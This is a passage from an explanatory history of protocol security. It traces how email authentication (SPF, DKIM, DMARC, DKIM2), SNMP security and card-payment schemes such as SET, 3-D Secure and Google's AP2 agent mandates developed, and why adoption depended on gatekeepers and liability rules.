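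X.400 lost to SMTP because its functions other than security made it expensive and unreliable. The security features were not the cause, since most products did not include them. Buyers were comparing the 1984 version of X.400 with SMTP, neither of which had signatures. The signatures added to X.400 after 1984 disappeared along with the rest of it.

### Signatures for each person

Internet engineers had their own designs for signed email. The IETF published Privacy Enhanced Mail (PEM) in 1993. Like X.400, PEM relied on certification authorities. So did its successor, S/MIME, which many office mail programs support. Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991 and let users vouch for one another's keys instead. All three put the signature inside the message, so mail servers did not have to change. If Okafor signed every order and the supplier insisted on her signature, the thief's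 forgery would fail.

None of them came into general use, and X.400 would have faced the same main difficulty. RARE reported in 1994 that nobody had solved how to distribute secret keys to large numbers of users, whether for PEM or for X.400. It was also unclear how people would comfortably get keys of 512 to 1,024 bits into their software. The software remained hard to use. In a 1999 experiment by Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar, only a third of 12 people managed to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP within 90 minutes.

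Even with perfect software, the first users would have gained little. Okafor needs a key, and the supplier needs a program that can check her signature and a reason to trust the key. Even with that program, the supplier can't refuse unsigned orders without losing business if its other customers don't sign, so the thief can leave the signature out. A signature offers little protection until most people sign and a missing one looks suspicious. Encryption is even harder to start using, because Okafor can't encrypt an order until the supplier has its own key.

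Klensin and Murchison find numerous programs for S/MIME and PGP in 2026, but the vast majority of email is still not encrypted with either. Signatures may be somewhat more common, but most recipients still have no reason to distrust an unsigned message.

### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

In the 2000s engineers took up an easier problem. They set out to verify the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, and left the person aside. A domain's owner already controls its entries in the DNS (Domain Name System), the internet's directory of names, so the owner can publish keys and rules there. Northfield might publish three records:

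```
northfield.example
    "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all"
s1._domainkey.northfield.example
    "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIBIjAN..."
_dmarc.northfield.example
    "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@northfield.example"
```

The first record, for SPF (Sender Policy Framework), lists the IP addresses that may send mail for Northfield. Here the only one is 192.0.2.10, and "-all" rules out the rest. The supplier's server takes the domain from MAIL FROM, looks up that domain's list, and checks whether the connecting computer's address is on it. Forging that address is difficult because SMTP runs over TCP.

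The second is for DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) and holds a public key. Northfield's mail server signs the message's text and selected header lines, including From, and adds the signature and the signing domain's name to the message. The supplier's server fetches the public key and checks the signature. But any domain may sign any message, so a valid DKIM signature does not by itself show that the From line is true.

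DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) connects these checks to the From line. A message passes DMARC if at least one of these conditions holds:

- SPF passes, and the domain in MAIL FROM aligns with the domain in the From line.
- DKIM passes, and the signing domain aligns with the domain in the From line.

Under the usual "relaxed" rule, two domains align if they fall under the same organisation's domain, as mail.northfield.example and northfield.example do. A "strict" rule requires an exact match. In its third record, Northfield asks receivers to reject mail that fails and to send reports about it. It could instead choose "quarantine", which usually means the spam folder, or "none", which is a request for no action.

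The thief owns attacker.example and has listed his own server in its SPF record, so his message passes SPF. He has also signed the message with a key for attacker.example, so DKIM passes. But the From line contains northfield.example, which does not align with attacker.example in either check. DMARC therefore fails, and the supplier's server follows Northfield's policy and refuses the message. If the thief puts Okafor's address in MAIL FROM instead, SPF fails because his server is not on Northfield's list, and he can't produce a DKIM signature for Northfield without its private key.

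He could still register northfield-orders.example, publish all three records for it, and pass every test. He could also steal Okafor's password and send the order through Northfield's own server, which would sign it.

### What forwarding breaks

Legitimate mail can fail these tests too. If the supplier's clerk automatically forwards her mail to another account, the forwarding server connects to the new provider from an address that is not on Northfield's SPF list. The DKIM signature stays valid if that server leaves the message unchanged. Mailing lists cause more trouble because many add a footer or a subject-line tag, which invalidates the signature.

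| | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor's order, sent directly | Passes for northfield.example | Passes for northfield.example | Passes |
| The thief's order | Passes for attacker.example | Passes for attacker.example | Fails, no alignment |
| Okafor's order, forwarded unchanged | Fails if the forwarder keeps her envelope address | Passes for northfield.example | Passes through DKIM |
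| Okafor's post to a list that adds a footer | Passes for the list's domain | Fails, text changed | Fails, no alignment |

This became a practical problem in April 2014, when Yahoo asked receivers to reject any mail from its domain that failed DMARC. Yahoo users' messages to mailing lists began to bounce when the lists passed them on to subscribers elsewhere. Many lists responded by replacing the author's address in the From line, which DMARC is meant to protect, with their own.

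The IETF's first remedy was ARC (Authenticated Received Chain), published as an experiment in 2019. Each server that handles a message records the results of its checks and signs them. The final receiver then has to decide whether to believe a forwarder's claim that the message was genuine when it arrived, which is difficult if the receiver has never dealt with that forwarder. According to DMARCguard's *DKIM2 (draft-ietf-dkim-dkim2-spec-01)* (2026), the IETF gave its DMARC working group a new charter in April 2026 solely to retire ARC by reclassifying it as historic.

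Its replacement is DKIM2. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) proposes that every server that forwards a message add a signature covering the envelope sender and recipient. A server that changes the message must also attach a "recipe" for undoing the change. If a mailing list adds a footer to Okafor's post, the recipe shows which lines to keep. The receiver uses it to rebuild her original text, then checks Northfield's signature on that text.

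At present a spammer can get one message signed by a reputable domain and resend it to millions of people with the signature intact. DKIM2 would include the recipient's address in the signature, so receivers could detect copies resent to other addresses.

### Two decades of adoption

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2006 | The IETF publishes SPF as an experiment |
| May 2007 | The IETF publishes DKIM |
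| March 2015 | The IETF publishes DMARC for information, not as a standard |
| February 2024 | Google and Yahoo begin to apply their rules for bulk senders |
| May 2025 | Microsoft begins to apply similar rules |
| May 2026 | The IETF publishes a revised DMARC on its standards track |
| November 2026 | DKIM2 reaches its ninth working-group revision, still as a draft |

At first, the large mailbox providers adopted these checks but most other organisations did not. *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (2015) examined the mail servers of the million most popular websites. Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook all authenticated their mail, but only 1.1 percent of the more than 700,000 other mail servers had a DMARC policy.

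SPF had spread further because it needs only a DNS record and no signing software. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) cites earlier counts that found SPF records for 47 percent and later 54.1 percent of the top million domains. Its own survey of 12 million domains found them for 56.5 percent. The samples differ, so these figures do not measure growth precisely. They also overstate the protection, because 34.7 percent of the domains allowed more than 100,000 IP addresses to send their mail. Such a list often covers all the servers of a large hosting company, and an attacker who rents space on one of them may pass SPF as somebody else.

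Google and Yahoo then made authentication a condition of delivery. Since February 2024, anyone who writes to a personal Gmail account has needed SPF or DKIM. Those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day need both, plus a DMARC record and a From domain that aligns with the SPF or DKIM domain. They must also keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent and let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. Yahoo's rules are similar. In May 2025, Microsoft began requiring SPF, DKIM and DMARC from domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail.

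A company that had ignored DMARC for nine years now had a reason to set it up, because its newsletters and invoices might not arrive without it. Google later reported, from its own data, that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users had fallen by 65 percent. That figure covers all unauthenticated mail, much of which came from legitimate senders who had neglected to set up authentication.

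But the rules leave a large gap because they accept a DMARC record with the policy "none", which means the domain's owner asks receivers to do nothing about forgeries. If Northfield had published "none" to satisfy Google, the thief's message could still have reached the supplier. The full requirements also apply only to bulk senders, and the thief is sending a single order.

*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) replaces the 2015 document and mostly tidies it up. Receivers no longer need an outside list to work out which domains belong to the same organisation, because they can search upwards through the DNS instead (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026). Domain owners can also set a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist, so Northfield can ask receivers to reject mail from an invented address at accounts.northfield.example.

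DKIM2 is further off. CaptainDNS's *DKIM2* (2026) notes that the working group missed its target of finishing the documents by the end of 2025. PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained* (2026) reported in August 2026 that no major mailbox provider supported it yet.

### What a passing message proves

When Okafor's real order passes DMARC, the supplier knows that it came from a system authorised by Northfield. That is more than X.400 gave most of its users in practice. But an order sent by a colleague at her desk, or by a thief with her password, would pass too. DMARC restores proof of the sending organisation, though it has no equivalent of X.400's certificate for the person and carries no information about authority or approval.

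With DKIM, if the supplier keeps the whole message, it can later show that Northfield's server signed those exact words. Journalists have authenticated leaked emails this way. The check also requires the public key, which Northfield may remove from the DNS when it changes keys, so somebody needs to have saved a copy.

Receipts are still unreliable. An SMTP extension lets a sender ask for notice of successful delivery, but servers do not have to support it and the notice carries no signature. Mail programs can ask recipients to confirm that they have read a message, but recipients can decline. DKIM2 would make delivery reports harder to forge and send them only to systems that had handled the message, but it would not give Okafor the supplier's signature on her order.

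Domain checks spread more widely than personal signatures because they required much less work from people. One administrator at Northfield can set up all three records for every employee, and the supplier's server can check them without the clerk doing anything. Adoption also depended on a mail provider with enough users to enforce the checks. Gmail could reject unauthenticated mail because few businesses can do without contact with Gmail users, whereas Northfield's supplier could not have imposed the same requirement on its customers.

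This arrangement has given a few companies a lot of power over email. They decide what counts as a bulk sender and how many complaints are too many, and a small organisation that can no longer reach Gmail users has little bargaining power. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much legitimate mail these companies reject. The basic requirements are fairly easy to meet, since a small sender can publish an SPF record in minutes and sign messages with free software. Keeping up with changes is harder for a club or school that runs its own server than for a company with email staff.

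DKIM2 could widen that difference, because its recipes require mailing-list software to record every change it makes. Three engineers wrote the main draft, one each from Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, a smaller provider. *DKIM2 Deployment Profile* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, would make the recipes optional and require only a smaller core that universities and small operators could add to their existing servers.

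## How SNMP displaced CMIP and left devices behind a shared password

In network management, a program called the manager remotely reads and changes the settings of routers, switches and other equipment. A forged management message can take effect as soon as a device receives it, unlike a forged email, which has to deceive somebody before it does any harm. OSI's network-management protocol, CMIP (Common Management Information Protocol), lost to SNMP (Simple Network Management Protocol), which at first protected devices with only a shared password, sent unencrypted. The IETF added much stronger security to SNMP in 1993 but removed that security in 1996.

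### Settings that act as commands

SNMP treats a device as a list of variables, which a manager can read with a "get" message or change with a "set" message. In *A Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP)*, Case, Fedor and colleagues (1990) explain that this makes separate commands unnecessary. To restart a device, for example, the manager could set a variable that holds the number of seconds until the next reboot. By 1996, modems, printers and backup power supplies had standard lists of variables, as did routers.

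Suppose Northfield Water has a router at a pumping station, and the router's third port connects the pump controls to head office. The message below turns that port off. SNMP sends it in a binary format, but the contents are these:

```
version:    SNMPv1
community:  northfield-rw
operation:  set
variable:   ifAdminStatus.3
value:      down
```

The second line is the "community string", and it is the only protection. The router accepts a request if the string is on its list. One string may permit only reading while another permits changes, and the owner can limit each to some of the variables. This is a crude form of authority that doesn't identify who sent the request, because everyone who manages the router uses the same string. The string works like a bearer token, and anyone who can watch the traffic can copy it. Attackers often didn't need to watch, because many products shipped with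 the strings "public" for reading and "private" for changes, and many owners never replaced them.

SNMP's designers knew this was weak. Their 1990 specification states that effective management requires a way to recognise genuine messages with a high degree of certainty, but it also allows a "trivial" service that accepts every message as genuine.

### A stopgap that became permanent

CMIP was more elaborate than SNMP. The managing program first opened a connection to the device, and the programs at both ends could identify themselves as they connected. Each request had an optional field for access-control information. Companion standards, published between 1992 and 1995, covered access rules, security alarms and audit trails, but SNMP was already in wide use by then. Telephone companies used CMIP to manage their transmission equipment, but most makers of internet equipment did not adopt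 it.

The internet's leaders had expected the opposite. In 1988 they planned to use SNMP for the short term and to look at OSI's system for the long term. Case, Fedor and colleagues (1988) published the first SNMP specification that August, and working products followed within months. SNMP's designers had given the device as little to do as possible, so the protocol was easy to add even to simple equipment. The Internet Activities Board, which oversaw the standards, told the engineers revising SNMP to be "extremely sensitive to the need to keep the SNMP simple". By May 1990 SNMP was a full standard, while the version of CMIP for TCP/IP networks was still a draft.

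SNMP's designers postponed security partly for political reasons. According to *Introduction and Applicability Statements for Internet Standard Management Framework* (Case, Mundy and colleagues, 2002), they expected a serious security scheme to be contentious and hard to get approved, because "security" meant different things to different people. Some users also did not need strong authentication. The designers therefore left a place for it in the architecture, to be filled "later".

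### Security by parties

The IETF published its first security standards for SNMP in 1992. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that a new proposal had reopened the design two weeks after it seemed finished, and repeated a warning against shipping products based on it. The new proposal grew into SNMPv2, which the IETF published in 1993. SNMPv2 had improvements unrelated to security, including larger counters for fast connections, a way to read many variables at once, and more informative errors.

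Its security depended on "parties". A party was a role that a program took on for certain exchanges, with its own secret key, clock and rules about encryption. IETF's *Administrative Model for SNMPv2* (1993) presents this as a departure from communities, because every message identified both its source and its intended recipient. If Northfield's manager wanted to turn off the router's port, the exchange went roughly like this:

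1. The manager chose a party for itself and one on the router, and named both in the message.
2. It added the time and a hash computed from the message and a secret key that the router also held.
3. The router computed the hash again with its own copy of the key, and discarded the message if the two hashes differed or the message was too old.
4. The router looked up whether the manager's party had permission to change that variable.

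An eavesdropper could no longer copy a password and use it, and a recorded message soon expired. But the manager and the router both had to hold matching records for every party. According to an early account of the design in The Simple Times, an SNMP newsletter, even a message with no security turned on needed the database of parties and "a wrapper inside a wrapper inside a wrapper".

### How the IETF took the security out

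In December 1994 the SNMPv2 working group met to decide what to change before the standard advanced. *Minutes of the SNMP Version 2 Working Group (SNMPV2)* (McCloghrie, 1994) records what companies that had built it reported. Cisco had been shipping party security in its current router software since October. Few customers were using SNMPv2, though two months was a short trial. Cabletron, another equipment maker, had seen little demand. Epilogue, which sold SNMP source code to manufacturers, knew of at least one customer that used the security.

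The engineers disagreed about how burdensome the software was. Epilogue's code was about two and a half times the size of its SNMPv1 product, mostly because of the tables of parties. But Steve Waldbusser of Carnegie Mellon University thought this increase was insignificant compared with the rest of the management code in a normal device. Another company, SNMP Research, had fitted a minimal version into 256 kilobytes of working memory.

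Setting up the security was the harder problem. Hewlett-Packard's engineers had in mind networks of 25,000 devices, where somebody had to configure the security and keep it up to date. David Harrington of Cabletron said very large networks needed more than the roughly 65,000 parties that the tables could number. If each pairing of an administrator with a device takes two parties, a network of 25,000 devices would exceed that limit with two administrators. Waldbusser said people could not remember that much information and, more importantly, there was no standard way to load it into a new device.

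Waldbusser's remedy was a set of conventions that let people type a user name and password while the software handled the parties. Hewlett-Packard's engineers thought the underlying framework was sound and that these conventions made about 99 percent of it manageable. Marshall Rose, a co-author of SNMPv2 who had implemented five or six versions of the security framework, said drastic changes at that stage would be "looney tunes".

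Bob Natale of American Computer suggested releasing SNMPv2's other improvements first and adding security in a second stage. Others objected that this would put users through several incompatible transitions, and the group postponed the question. Thirteen months later, without having planned to, the IETF did roughly what Natale had suggested.

During 1995 the group turned against parties and looked for a replacement. In August, McCloghrie, Rose and Waters (1995) reviewed the candidates in *Towards Rough Concensus and Running Code*. They favoured their own proposal, which gave each administrator a user name and a key. They wanted the group to reject two rival proposals and asked for four more to be considered "completely assimilated by ours". They also found that another proposal would let an attacker change any variable on the device by claiming to be the user "root" in an unauthenticated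 message.

McCloghrie explained in The Simple Times (1996) that the party-based security had proved "unworkable in deployment" and that the group could not agree on a replacement. As a last-minute compromise, it went back to SNMPv1's community string so that the "good technology" in the rest of SNMPv2 could move forward. *Introduction to Community-based SNMPv2* (Case, McCloghrie and colleagues, 1996) defined the result, known as SNMPv2c. Its full security section reads, "Security issues are not discussed in this memo."

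McCloghrie was promoting one of the replacements, so he had a reason to criticize parties, though he had also helped to design them. Shawn Routhier of Epilogue, who had worked on code for both, reached a similar view in the same issue of The Simple Times. He thought party security had failed because users had to deploy all the information about the parties, not because it was difficult to program. The competing designs did not differ much in what they protected. Glenn Waters wrote that the user-based scheme had, in practice, the same goals as the party model.

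X.400's signatures stayed in the standard even though buyers ignored them, but SNMP's own standards body removed party security because it was delaying all the other improvements, which were ready. The working group released those improvements without ever deciding that SNMP didn't need security.

If the IETF had held SNMPv2 back, most administrators would have stayed on SNMPv1, which used the same community string, so releasing SNMPv2 without party security immediately harmed only the few who had turned that security on. The greater harm probably came later, because once administrators could have the bigger counters and faster reading without any security, they had much less reason to adopt a secure version.

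### What SNMPv3 restored

The IETF shut down the working group in December 1995, and its members split into two camps. One wanted a minimal secure version for simple devices as soon as possible. The other wanted to address the needs of large networks at the same time, fearing that the security would otherwise not suit them. Harrington recalls in The Simple Times (1997) that a compromise on one point often turned out to damage something else that one of the camps cared about. The message format was especially hard to agree on because nobody would be able to change it later.

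A new working group, formed in March 1997, got around this by making the parts replaceable. Each SNMPv3 message has a field that identifies the security scheme in use, so the first scheme did not have to satisfy everyone forever. That scheme kept users and dropped parties. It restored three protections:

- Authentication. The software turns an administrator's password into a key and combines it with the device's identifier, which produces a different key for every device. A thief who extracts the key from one router cannot use it on another. As in the party model, a hash made with the key protects each message, and devices reject old messages.
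- Encryption. This uses a second key. It was optional, largely because many countries restricted the export of encryption products.
- Access control. The owner can specify which variables each group of users may read and which they may change.

Northfield could now let a technician read the router's traffic counters without letting her turn off a port. It would also know whose key had authenticated a request, which is a first step toward a record of who did what. But the router holds the same key as the technician, so the hash, unlike a digital signature, would not convince an outsider that she had sent the message. SNMPv3 also has no equivalent of approval, so the router turns off the port at her request if her account has permission.

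SNMPv3 became a full standard in December 2002, more than 14 years after the first SNMP specification. The IETF reclassified SNMPv1 and SNMPv2c as "historic" to discourage their use. In their 2002 account, Case and colleagues admitted that this could not stop anyone from selling or using the older versions, and they expected many products to support all three. They warned that securing a device with SNMPv3 while leaving the older versions enabled was like posting armed guards at the front door and leaving the back door open. They described SNMPv3 as SNMPv2 with security and administration added, so an administrator content with a community string gained little by switching.

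### Community strings in 2026

In July 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) was still asking administrators to switch to SNMPv3. NSA's *Reducing the Risk of Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP) Abuse* (2026) recommends using only SNMPv3, with both authentication and encryption turned on, and upgrading devices that cannot do this. It also recommends different passwords for authentication and encryption, separate accounts for reading and changing settings, a separate network for management traffic, and access lists that allow only known managers to connect.

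The information sheet warns that SNMPv3 is not enough on its own. It advises owners to list the variables their monitoring needs and block the rest, which limits what an attacker with a stolen password can do. The NSA first issued this guidance in January 2017 and only slightly reworded it for 2026.

NSA's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026), which 19 agencies from 13 countries issued the same month, describes attacks on devices whose owners have not followed this advice. A unit of Russia's Federal Security Service scans the internet for devices that accept default or common community strings. It then sends "set" messages that make a device send a copy of its configuration, which can include passwords. The agencies say this activity has gone on for more than a decade and has compromised networks in several critical sectors. The unit relies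 mainly on SNMP scanning, though it sometimes exploits software flaws too.

The messages carry forged source addresses, which work here because SNMP normally runs over UDP, a protocol without TCP's opening exchange.

Neither document estimates how many devices still accept SNMPv1 or SNMPv2c. A scan of the public internet would count only some of them, since much of this equipment is on private networks and a device may ignore a scanner that does not know its community string. The agencies say that current devices should no longer need the old versions, so those versions remain in use mostly because of old equipment and old configurations.

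Moving to SNMPv3 mainly protects the owner's own network, so owners have more incentive to do it than internet providers have to filter forged packets. But the SNMP manager and every device have to change together, someone has to create the users and keys, and the old versions keep working if nobody makes the change. SNMP has no gatekeeper comparable to Gmail, because an organisation's management traffic normally passes only between its own machines. Equipment makers come closest, since they could ship devices with the old versions turned off.

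## How SSL displaced SET and left card orders unsigned

Card payments, unlike SNMP, have always had a gatekeeper, because a shop that accepts Visa cards has to follow Visa's rules. On 1 February 1996 Visa and Mastercard announced a joint standard for internet card payments, Secure Electronic Transaction (SET). American Banker's *An Introduction to SET and Its Properties* lists Microsoft, IBM and Netscape among the companies that helped develop it. Under SET the customer signed each purchase, but shoppers instead typed their card numbers into web pages over SSL, as TLS was then called, without signing anything. The card companies have since restored parts of SET's protection, mostly by changing who pays for fraud.

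### A purchase under SET

Suppose Okafor buys Northfield's 40 pumps with a company card. Stallings (2000), in *The SET Standard & E-Commerce*, describes the steps:

1. Okafor's bank checks her identity and signs a certificate that ties her public key to her card.
2. She chooses the pumps on the supplier's website, which returns an order form with the total and an order number.
3. Her "wallet", a program on her computer, fetches and checks two certificates, one for the supplier and one for the payment gateway that connects the supplier to the banks.
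4. The wallet writes an order for the supplier and a payment instruction for the bank. It encrypts the payment instruction so that the supplier can't read it, signs the two together, and sends everything to the supplier.
5. The supplier checks the signature, forwards the payment instruction to the gateway, and sends Okafor a signed acknowledgement.

Under SET, the supplier did not need to see the buyer's card number, and the bank did not see what she had bought. Of the six kinds of safety feature, SET offered identity, approval and a record. The supplier's acknowledgement came close to a fourth, commitment. As with any digital signature, a thief with access to her digital wallet could also sign.

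### One signature for two messages

If the wallet had signed the order and the payment separately, a dishonest supplier could have paired the payment with a different order. For example, if the supplier still had an order that Okafor signed last year for 40 cheaper P-100 pumps, it could ship those and use the two genuine signatures to claim that today's $12,000 was for the old order.

SET's "dual signature" prevents this. The wallet hashes each message, joins the two hashes, hashes the result and signs that:

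```
signature = Sign( H( H(payment) joined with H(order) ) )
```

Here is the calculation for the pumps, with invented four-character hashes in place of SET's 40-character ones:

```
H(payment: $12,000 from Okafor's card)  = a41f
H(order: 40 P-200 pumps)                = 7c02
H(a41f7c02)                             = e95b   <- Okafor signs this
```

The supplier receives the order, the payment's hash (a41f) and the signature. It hashes the order to get 7c02, hashes the two values together to get e95b, and compares that with the value Okafor signed. The bank receives the payment instruction, the order's hash (7c02) and the signature. It hashes the instruction to get a41f, combines the two hashes in the same way and also gets e95b. Each has verified its own half and the link to the other half without reading the other half.

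If the supplier now produces the P-100 order, its hash is, say, 19d3. H(a41f19d3) is not e95b, so the check fails. The supplier would need to find a different order with the hash 7c02, which is not feasible with full-length hashes.

The example simplifies SET's order message, which referred to the order form instead of listing the goods, so anyone settling a dispute would have needed the form too.

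### Why merchants took card numbers over SSL

Browsers already included SSL, so buyers needed nothing else, and a merchant needed one certificate for its server. SSL hid the card number from eavesdroppers but not from the merchant, who could store it and lose it to a thief.

SET's specification ran to nearly 1,000 pages. *On your mark, get SET, wait!* (Roberts, 1998) reported that one transaction required 8 to 12 cryptographic computations and took up to 90 seconds. Chase Manhattan tried SET with 25 of its own employees and found that products that complied with the standard didn't necessarily work together. Chase also had no good answer for a customer whose purchase failed, since the fault might lie in the wallet, either of two gateways, or the customer's modem. *Security of Electronic Payment Systems* (2017) points out that a customer could shop only from a computer that held her key.

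Faster computers and better software would have solved some of this. The distribution of costs was harder to fix.

| Party | What SET would have cost | What SET offered |
|---|---|---|
| Cardholder | Installing a wallet and getting a certificate | Privacy, but little extra protection from fraud |
| Bank that issued the card | Checking identities, issuing certificates, answering calls for help | Fewer disputes, though merchants already paid for most online fraud |
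| Merchant | New software, alongside SSL | Lower fees and fewer reversed payments |
| Merchant's bank | A gateway able to handle the computation | Less risk from merchants who couldn't repay |

US law limited a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card use to $50. A customer who denied making a purchase could ask her bank for a chargeback, which reversed the payment. For phone and web orders, the merchant had no signed slip to show and usually bore the loss. Buyers therefore had little financial reason to install a SET wallet.

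Merchants had a reason to want SET but couldn't use it until banks had issued certificates and buyers had installed wallets. Wal-Mart's manager for online retail told Roberts that consumers would have to adopt SET first, and that Wal-Mart would keep accepting SSL anyway. Visa and Mastercard offered to charge merchants the lower fees for purchases in shops. But the issuing banks, which had the most work to do, receive most of those fees, so they would have earned less per sale.

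In November 2000, Stallings, who had favoured OSI's applications over TCP/IP's in 1988, still expected SET to become the standard because the two largest card companies supported it. The companies could have refused payments over SSL, as Gmail now refuses unauthenticated mail, but they never did. This would have turned away almost all of the web's card business.

An executive whose company publicly supported SET told Roberts anonymously that it was "a giant waste of time". He had a point about buyers, because SSL and the refund rules together protected them adequately without any effort on their part. Few people lost a feature they had been using. In 1998 Mastercard's 82 SET projects in 32 countries, including one with 100,000 US cardholders, were still trials. Merchants lost the most, because they kept paying for orders that customers denied placing.

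### 3-D Secure moves the loss to the bank

Visa introduced 3-D Secure in 2001, and Mastercard and other card companies adopted it under their own brand names. When Okafor entered her card number, the supplier's site sent her browser to a page run by her bank, where she typed a password. The bank then returned a signed statement that she had passed the check. She needed no wallet or certificate. Some versions of SET had already moved in this direction. *Security of Electronic Payment Systems* describes one in which the wallet ran on a server and the bank completed the purchase after checking the customer's secret code.

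3-D Secure restored a check on the buyer's identity but not SET's other protections. The merchant still saw the card number, and Okafor did not sign the order. However, the card companies added a rule that if the bank had authenticated a purchase and the buyer later denied making it, the bank generally bore the loss instead of the merchant.

Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, security researchers at Cambridge, argued in 2010 that 3-D Secure had poor technology but the right economics, at least for banks and merchants. The bank's page often appeared inside the shop's page, without an address bar, so a customer couldn't tell it from a fake. Yet 3-D Secure had hundreds of millions of accounts, while better-designed login schemes had failed to spread.

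Some buyers gave up when the password page appeared, which gave merchants a reason to avoid it. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 orders of $100 each and makes $20 profit on each honest one. If five orders are fraudulent, the shop loses goods that cost it $80 on each, or $400 in all. If 3-D Secure prevents that loss but drives away 5 percent of buyers, the shop loses about 50 sales and $1,000 of profit. The shop would be better off using 3-D Secure only if fewer than about 2 percent of buyers gave up.

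Actual abandonment varied widely. Adyen, a payment company, reported in 2014 that 3-D Secure reduced completed purchases by more than 40 percent in the United States but slightly increased them in Britain, where shoppers had used it for years. Those figures came from Adyen's customers, but a difference that large helps explain why American merchants mostly left 3-D Secure off.

### Chip cards and the 2015 liability shift

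The United States adopted chip cards late, and the timing shows how much a liability rule can affect adoption. A thief can copy a card's magnetic stripe, but the chip produces a new code for each purchase, which makes a copied card much harder to use. Until October 2015, the issuing bank usually paid when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. From then on, the shop paid if the genuine card had a chip and its terminal couldn't read chips.

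According to Visa, 392,000 US merchant locations accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 2.7 million did by December 2017. Counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded fell by 76 percent over roughly the same period. Banks were already sending out chip cards, so the rule wasn't the only cause, but European shops had already used the chip for a decade.

The rule's limits also affected what people used. Visa's version covered counterfeit cards but not lost or stolen ones, and most American banks issued chip cards that did not require a PIN. A chip also does not protect an order placed by typing in the card number. In Europe, thieves had moved to online purchases after chip cards arrived, which gave banks there a reason to promote 3-D Secure.

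### Version 2 and the European rule

EMVCo, which the card companies own, published a redesigned 3-D Secure in 2016. The merchant now sends the bank information about the purchase, such as the buyer's device and delivery address. The bank approves purchases that look safe without asking the buyer anything, and asks for a code or a fingerprint for the rest. Visa, which was promoting the redesign, forecast 70 percent fewer abandoned purchases. The redesign reverses one of SET's aims, which was to limit what the bank learned about each order.

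European law then made authentication compulsory for many online payments. The rule on strong customer authentication took effect in September 2019, but regulators gave online card payments until the end of 2020. The buyer must supply two of three things: something she knows, something she has, and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. The resulting code must be tied to the amount and the payee, so that changing either makes it invalid. Okafor's approval would therefore cover the $12,000 and the supplier, but not the order for 40 pumps. SET's payment instruction recorded much of the same information.

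Banks can skip the check for some payments of up to €500 if their fraud rates are low enough. By law, the buyer owes nothing when the check is missing, unless she acted fraudulently. A merchant or merchant's bank that fails to accept strong authentication must compensate the buyer's bank. An American merchant could weigh fraud against lost sales when deciding whether to use 3-D Secure, but a European merchant that left it off risked having its payments refused.

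In 2024 the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority reported that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply. Payments abroad are riskier for other reasons too, so the rule accounts for only part of that difference.

### AP2's mandates beside SET's signature

Google's AP2 has returned to signed orders. In an example from its documentation, an agent buys a pair of gold trainers for $199. The shop signs a checkout that lists the shoes, the price and a 30-day return policy. The shop then receives a *Checkout Mandate*, which contains the signed checkout and its hash. The payment companies receive a *Payment Mandate*, which contains the amount, the shop's name, the card and the same hash, but doesn't list the shoes. Anyone who later holds both mandates can match them by their shared hash.

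| | SET | AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Link between order and payment | One signature over both hashes | Two signed mandates that contain the checkout's hash |
| Merchant's signature | On an acknowledgement, after the customer signs | On the checkout, before the customer or agent signs |
| Who signs for the customer | The wallet on her computer | The user, or the company that supplies the agent |
| Purchase while the customer is away | Not part of the basic purchase | The user signs limits, and the agent signs the purchase |

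A hash can reveal a message if there are few possible messages. A bank that knew the price was $199 could hash every $199 checkout the shop might produce and look for a match. AP2 therefore requires a type of signature that includes a random number. The signature is part of the hashed text, so the bank can't reproduce the hash by guessing which shoes the customer bought.

In the documentation's example, the user's payment mandate allows up to $200 at one shop and expires after an hour. The agent signs the actual payment 13 seconds after those limits take effect. Letting an agent sign within the user's limits is the main addition to SET, whose designers assumed a person at a computer.

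AP2 also avoids much of the setup that SET required, because the agent's supplier can sign for the user. Merchants may still decide they don't need it. According to AP2's documentation, an ordinary web checkout can often replace the signed process when the user is present to approve the purchase.

AP2 specifies how to check mandates and receipts in a dispute but leaves others to resolve it. US law treats a credit card charge as unauthorised if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A shopper whose agent misread her instructions may have trouble showing this, because she did give the agent authority to buy. A signed limit would help her if the agent exceeded it, but would help the merchant if the agent bought the wrong shoes within it.

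### Rival schemes in late 2026

AP2 had more than 60 partner organisations soon after its launch, according to CMSWire, but SET had an impressive list of supporters too. In April 2026 Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, where a working group is developing it together with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a similar framework for recording what a shopper authorised. AP2's designers had the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard, in mind, but its documentation makes AP2's mandates an extension that platforms declare support for, so a merchant can't count on receiving them from every agent.

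| Scheme | How it works | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Linked mandates for the goods and the payment | In development at FIDO; optional in UCP |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Helps merchants tell verified agents from other bots | Visa reported live agent purchases in Europe with more than 30 banks and merchants in July 2026 |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Only registered agents can pay, using substitute card numbers | Mastercard says all its European card issuers can use it |
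| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe | Passes the merchant a payment token limited to one seller and amount | Mastercard's head of product no longer expects it to be a pillar of agent shopping |
| x402, from Coinbase | The server asks for payment, and the agent repeats its request with a signed payment | About 137 million payments on one network by October 2026 |

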